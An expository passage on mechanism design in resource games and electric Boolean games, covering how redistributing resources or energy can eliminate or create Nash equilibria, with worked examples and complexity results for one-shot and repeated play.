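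Troquard compares the designer to a judge who divides property in a divorce. Ann owns an alarm clock and wants a year's worth of bread. Ben owns a breadmaker and two years' worth of flour, and wants the clock. If both prefer to contribute less, the only equilibrium is that neither contributes anything. The judge gives Ann the breadmaker and half the flour, and gives Ben the clock and the other half. In the only equilibrium that results, Ann uses everything she received, Ben uses the clock but not his flour, and both get what they wanted.

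If surplus is harmless and players care only about success, contributing more never hurts a player. Everyone contributing everything is therefore an equilibrium under any redistribution. Equilibria are also easier to check, because the only deviation to examine for each player is contributing everything.

A preference for contributing less can leave a game without any equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben own one log each, Ann wants a fire with at least one log, and Ben wants one with at least two. If the fire has no logs, Ann adds hers. Ben then adds his, so Ann takes hers back, and Ben takes his back too because one log isn't enough for him. If the designer gives both logs to Ben, he uses them both, and both players get the fire they want.

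With this preference, a program has to look for three kinds of profitable change:

- a player who fails could succeed by contributing everything
- a player who succeeds could take back one item and still succeed
- a player who fails has contributed something, and could take it back

An algorithm in Troquard's *Nash Equilibria And Their Elimination In Resource Games* (2016) missed the last of these, and the later paper corrects it.

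The test that gives everything to one player also works, under all four sets of assumptions, when the designer wants to eliminate a pile. Players may be able to produce the same pile in several ways. Suppose that under some division none of these ways is an equilibrium. Then in any one of them, some player gains by changing the pile. If this player owns everything, they can produce both piles alone and still prefer the new one. There is then only one way to produce the old pile, so it is not an equilibrium.

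Troquard found no similar test for construction when players care only about success. However, giving everything to one player is enough if that player succeeds with the pile the designer wants, or if they could not succeed with any selection of the available items and so have no reason to change the pile.

Even deciding whether a pile of resources is enough to make a given item is NP-complete in the simplest useful version of the logic, whereas checking a goal in a Boolean game only requires evaluating a formula. The next table gives upper bounds on the complexity of the problems for that version, which are the same under both kinds of preferences.

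| Problem | Surplus is harmless | Surplus spoils the result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an equilibrium | P^NP | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Elimination | P^NP | Second level |
| Construction | Second level | Third level |

Troquard proves only NP-hardness or coNP-hardness as lower bounds, so some of these problems may be easier than the table suggests. With a richer logic that can also describe a choice between items, all three are PSPACE-complete.

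### Playing again and again

Energy matters more when players act repeatedly, because what they use now limits what they can do later. Harrenstein and colleagues also consider games with infinitely many rounds, in which some choices recharge a player's energy. Goals can then refer to time, such as "the lamp is on in every round" or "the lamp eventually comes on".

Suppose Ann's lamp uses 1 unit in each round it is on, Ben's uses 6, and each player gains 3 units in each round their lamp is off. Ann starts with 1 unit and Ben with 2. The designer wants at least one lamp on in every round. Ann can light her lamp in the first round, but that uses her only unit. Ben then has 5 units in the second round, one too few to light his, so both lamps are off.

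If the designer moves 1 unit from Ben to Ann before play, she can light her lamp for two rounds. By then Ben has 7 units, and he lights his lamp for one round while she recharges. She then has 3 units and he has 1, so they can repeat this pattern forever.

A designer who can also redistribute energy during play can make more courses of play possible. On his own, Ben has to leave his lamp off for at least two rounds for every round he lights it. If the designer gives him everybody's energy after each round, and Ann leaves her lamp off, he can light his lamp every second round. Harrenstein and colleagues report that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether redistribution during play can give players enough energy for some course of play with a given property. This leaves open whether the players would choose to play that way.

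*Rational Verification in Iterated Electric Boolean Games* (Oualhadj and Troquard, 2016) adds the players' incentives but lets the designer redistribute only at the start. Each player follows a strategy with finite memory. In one example, two children ask their mother for a comic and a puzzle every day. She earns $1 a day for each item she doesn't buy, and every sixth day she buys the comic for $4 and the puzzle for $6. She earns the $10 she needs in the five days before, so she can repeat this forever.

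Because the players' memories are finite, play always ends up in a loop like this one. A program can check that nobody runs out of energy before the loop or during its first pass, and that nobody has less energy at the end of the loop than at the start. For each player who misses their goal, it looks for another strategy that would reach it while the others keep theirs. There may be too many combinations of memory states to write down, but the program can explore them piece by piece in polynomial space. Checking an equilibrium is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-hard even with one player. Elimination and construction are also PSPACE-complete.

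In this model, everybody fails if anybody runs out of energy, so players have to consider each other's endowments. In another example, Ben wants his lamp on in every round, and lighting it uses no energy, but his strategy is to leave it off. Ann copies what he did in the previous round, and she uses 1 unit of energy each round her lamp is on. If Ben left his lamp on forever, Ann would eventually run out whatever her endowment, so he would fail anyway. He therefore has no reason to change his strategy, and no redistribution can eliminate this equilibrium.

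Oualhadj and Troquard state that the test with n divisions carries over to repeated play, but the rule that one player's shortage makes everybody fail can invalidate it. Suppose Ann and Ben have 2 units of a resource in total, and ringing a bell uses 1 unit. Ben wants to ring his bell in the first round, but his strategy is never to ring it. Ann is content whatever happens, and her strategy is to ring hers once in reply.

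| Ann's endowment | Ben's endowment | What happens if Ben rings | Is "nobody rings" an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | He can't afford to | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | Ann can't afford to reply, so both fail | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Ann replies and Ben succeeds | No |

A designer who checked only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that elimination is impossible. This can't happen in a game with one round, because the other players don't respond when one player switches. The PSPACE result still holds, since a program can directly check every division into whole units, one at a time.

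### When players share energy themselves

Players may redistribute energy without a designer. In the game with three switches, suppose each player starts with 1 unit. If Ben gives his unit to Ann, she can turn her switch off, and they both succeed. Cara fails and can't change this with her single unit. Likewise, Cara could help herself by giving her unit to Ben, and Ann could help herself by giving hers to Cara. If all three made these gifts at once, they would each have 1 unit again and nobody would succeed.

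*Endogenous Energy Reactive Modules Games* (Gutierrez, Hyland and colleagues, 2024) studies gifts of this kind before repeated play. The players announce their gifts simultaneously, the energy changes hands, and the game begins. Jackson and Wilkie's players promised payments that depended on what others did, but these gifts are unconditional because energy that arrived after the game would be useless. Each player can store only a limited amount of energy. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that unlimited storage would probably make the problems undecidable, meaning that no program could always solve them.

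To compare gifts, players have to predict what will happen afterwards, but the resulting game may have several equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues assume only that each player most prefers gifts after which they succeed in every equilibrium, then gifts after which they succeed in only some, then gifts after which they succeed in none. A set of gifts is stable if no player would do better by changing their own gifts.

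There may be no stable set of gifts. Suppose a robot with no energy wants to make one delivery, which takes 1 unit of energy to a near site or 2 units to a far one. Cara wants no delivery to the near site, Dan wants one there, and each has 1 unit to give.

| Who gives the robot a unit | What the robot does | Who would change their gift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | Dan, to get a delivery |
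| Dan | Delivers to the near site | Cara, so that it might go to the far site |
| Both | Delivers to either site | Dan, so that it can't reach the far site |
| Cara | Delivers to the near site | Cara, to prevent the delivery |

Whatever the gifts are, either Cara or Dan wants to change theirs.

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable set of gifts exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. Problems in this class take at most doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the input size. The problem is no harder than deciding whether the same kind of game without gifts has an equilibrium with a given property. It is much harder than Oualhadj and Troquard's problem because the program has to find the strategies instead of checking ones it receives. The result is the same if groups of players can change their gifts or their strategies together.

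### Removing every bad equilibrium at once

The tests for elimination and construction apply to one outcome at a time. Harrenstein and colleagues left open how to find a division of resources that removes all the bad equilibria without creating new bad ones.

A designer may be able to eliminate each bad equilibrium separately but not all of them at once. In the game with three switches and 3 units, suppose the designer considers an outcome bad if anybody fails. For each of the four outcomes that 3 units allow, some division eliminates it, but every division leaves one of them as an equilibrium. If nobody has 2 units, all the switches stay on, and if somebody does, that player turns their switch off.

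A redistribution can also create a good equilibrium and leave a bad one in place. In an example from Troquard, a fish wants oxygen, and its owner, Alan, wants oxygen for the fish and a drink for himself. Making the oxygen takes two units of water and an electrolysis process, and the drink takes one unit of water. The fish owns three units of water, Alan owns the process and the ability to drink, and both prefer to contribute less. Neither contributes anything in the only equilibrium.

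| New division | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| The fish gets the process, Alan gets everything else | Both contribute everything and succeed; nobody contributes |
| Alan gets everything | Alan contributes everything and both succeed |

In the first row, neither player can make the oxygen alone, and both need it to succeed, so neither has a reason to start. Giving everything to Alan solves the problem because he wants everything the fish wants, but a designer can't count on finding such a player.

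The general problem for electric Boolean games is no harder than the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. The designer needs a division of energy such that, for every bad outcome, some player lacks the energy for it or would gain by switching. This has the same form as strong delegation, which is complete for that level. If choices use no energy and the designer considers every outcome bad, the problem becomes deciding that an ordinary Boolean game has no equilibrium, so the general problem is at least as hard as the second level.

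Later work has solved related problems but not this one. In 2024, Gutierrez and colleagues still listed having a designer change players' energy levels to shape the stable outcomes as a topic for future research. The closest result is in Hyland's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies repeated games in which the designer changes the values of variables that the players' goals refer to, such as an interest rate. The problem is to decide whether some such scheme makes every equilibrium meet the designer's goal. This is 2EXPTIME-complete if the designer fixes the changes in advance. If the changes can depend on what the players have done so far, it is 2EXPTIME-hard, and Hyland's method takes triply exponential time. Unlike a redistribution of energy, these schemes don't have to keep a total constant. The thesis also covers gifts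 of energy before play, but leaves gifts during play as an open problem.
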